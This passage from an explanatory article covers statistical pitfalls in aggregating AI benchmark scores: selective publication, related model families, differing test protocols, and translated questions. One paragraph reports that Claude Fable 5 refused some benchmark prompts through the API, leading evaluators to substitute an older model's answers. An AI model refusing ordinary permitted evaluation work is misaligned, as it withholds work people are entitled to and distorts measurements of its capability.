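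Results that developers choose not to publish are a harder problem. Suppose a developer runs a system on eight benchmarks, and each gives a capability estimate with a random error of 3 index points. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 2.2 points too high, while the calculated standard error is only 1.5. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may select their results, and reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. A standard error could account for the selection only if the analyst modelled how developers choose what to publish, which is difficult without seeing the missing results.

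Entry to the index also depends on results, because Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. As the strongest systems approach 100% on more benchmarks, this rule will exclude some of them until harder tests are available.

### Systems from one family

Related systems provide less evidence about an item's difficulty than the same number of unrelated systems. If five versions of one base system all fail a question, they may share a single gap in their training data. The inflation factor for related items also applies to related systems. Thirty systems in six families of five, with a residual correlation of 0.5 within each family, provide only as much evidence about an item as ten unrelated systems. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeatedly querying one system may reduce noise but doesn't create independent respondents.

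Standard errors can account for much of the dependence between systems in the same family. For item parameters, the analyst can treat each family as a cluster, although six clusters are too few for a reliable estimate. For capability scores, clustering by item is enough, and it also gives a more accurate standard error for the difference between two systems in the same family. With a residual correlation of 0.5, that standard error is about 30% smaller than the independence assumption implies, because the shared errors cancel.

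A large family of related systems can still change what the score measures. If a developer releases twenty versions of one system, the differences among them will strongly influence which questions seem discriminating, and all the other systems' scores will change. Evaluators can limit this by estimating the item parameters either from one member of each family or with the same total weight for each family, and then scoring every system with those parameters.

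### Different protocols

Two leaderboards can give the same system different scores on the same questions because their testing protocols differ in the prompt, the method of extracting an answer or the number of attempts. Epoch AI notes that estimates of a system's capability can depend on how evaluators test it.

Takayama and Shimizu measured this directly with the 22 systems that have MMLU results both on the Open LLM Leaderboard and in HELM. Their method assumes that probabilities and right-or-wrong answers have the same mean, but they found systematic differences between the abilities estimated under the two protocols. They point out that the probability a system gives an option straight after the prompt may differ from its chance of reaching the right answer after reasoning.

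Systems tested under both protocols can be used to link them, but the link is less precise if their scores shift by different amounts. Suppose the 22 shared systems score 0.30 higher on average under the second protocol, and their true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.20. The average shift then has a standard error of 0.20/√22, or 0.043. But an evaluator who converts the score of a system tested under just one protocol doesn't know that system's shift, so the conversion has a standard error of 0.20 × √(1 + 1/22), or about 0.204. The standard error computed from either table alone doesn't include this uncertainty.

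Refusals caused a recent disagreement of this kind. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API produced refusals. Evaluators could count each refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded this substitution on about 8% of the tasks in its index.

Counting those tasks as failures could lower an accuracy score by up to eight percentage points. Near the middle of the curve, an eight-point drop corresponds to about 1.5 index points on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope of 0.21 by Epoch AI's estimate, and about 4 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Before a standard error has a clear meaning, the evaluator has to choose whether to count Opus 4.8's answers, which measures the service a customer receives, or to count those tasks as failures, which measures what Fable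 5 delivers alone.

### Translated questions

Translation raises a similar problem, because a question may have different item parameters in each language. Suppose a system of ability 1 answers an item with α = −1 and β = 2 correctly 73% of the time in English. If its success rate in Swahili is 50%, α could be −2 for the translated item, or the system's ability in Swahili could be 0.5. If the success rate changes in this way on every question, the response matrix can't show whether the translation made the test harder or the system is less able in Swahili.

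An analyst can detect when translation changes the difficulty of some questions more than others. If most questions become slightly harder in Swahili and a few become much harder, those few may be badly translated, and the analyst can give them separate parameters. Comparing ability across two languages also requires some questions that are equally difficult in both. Bilingual experts can help choose them, but a larger sample of translated questions can't replace their judgement.
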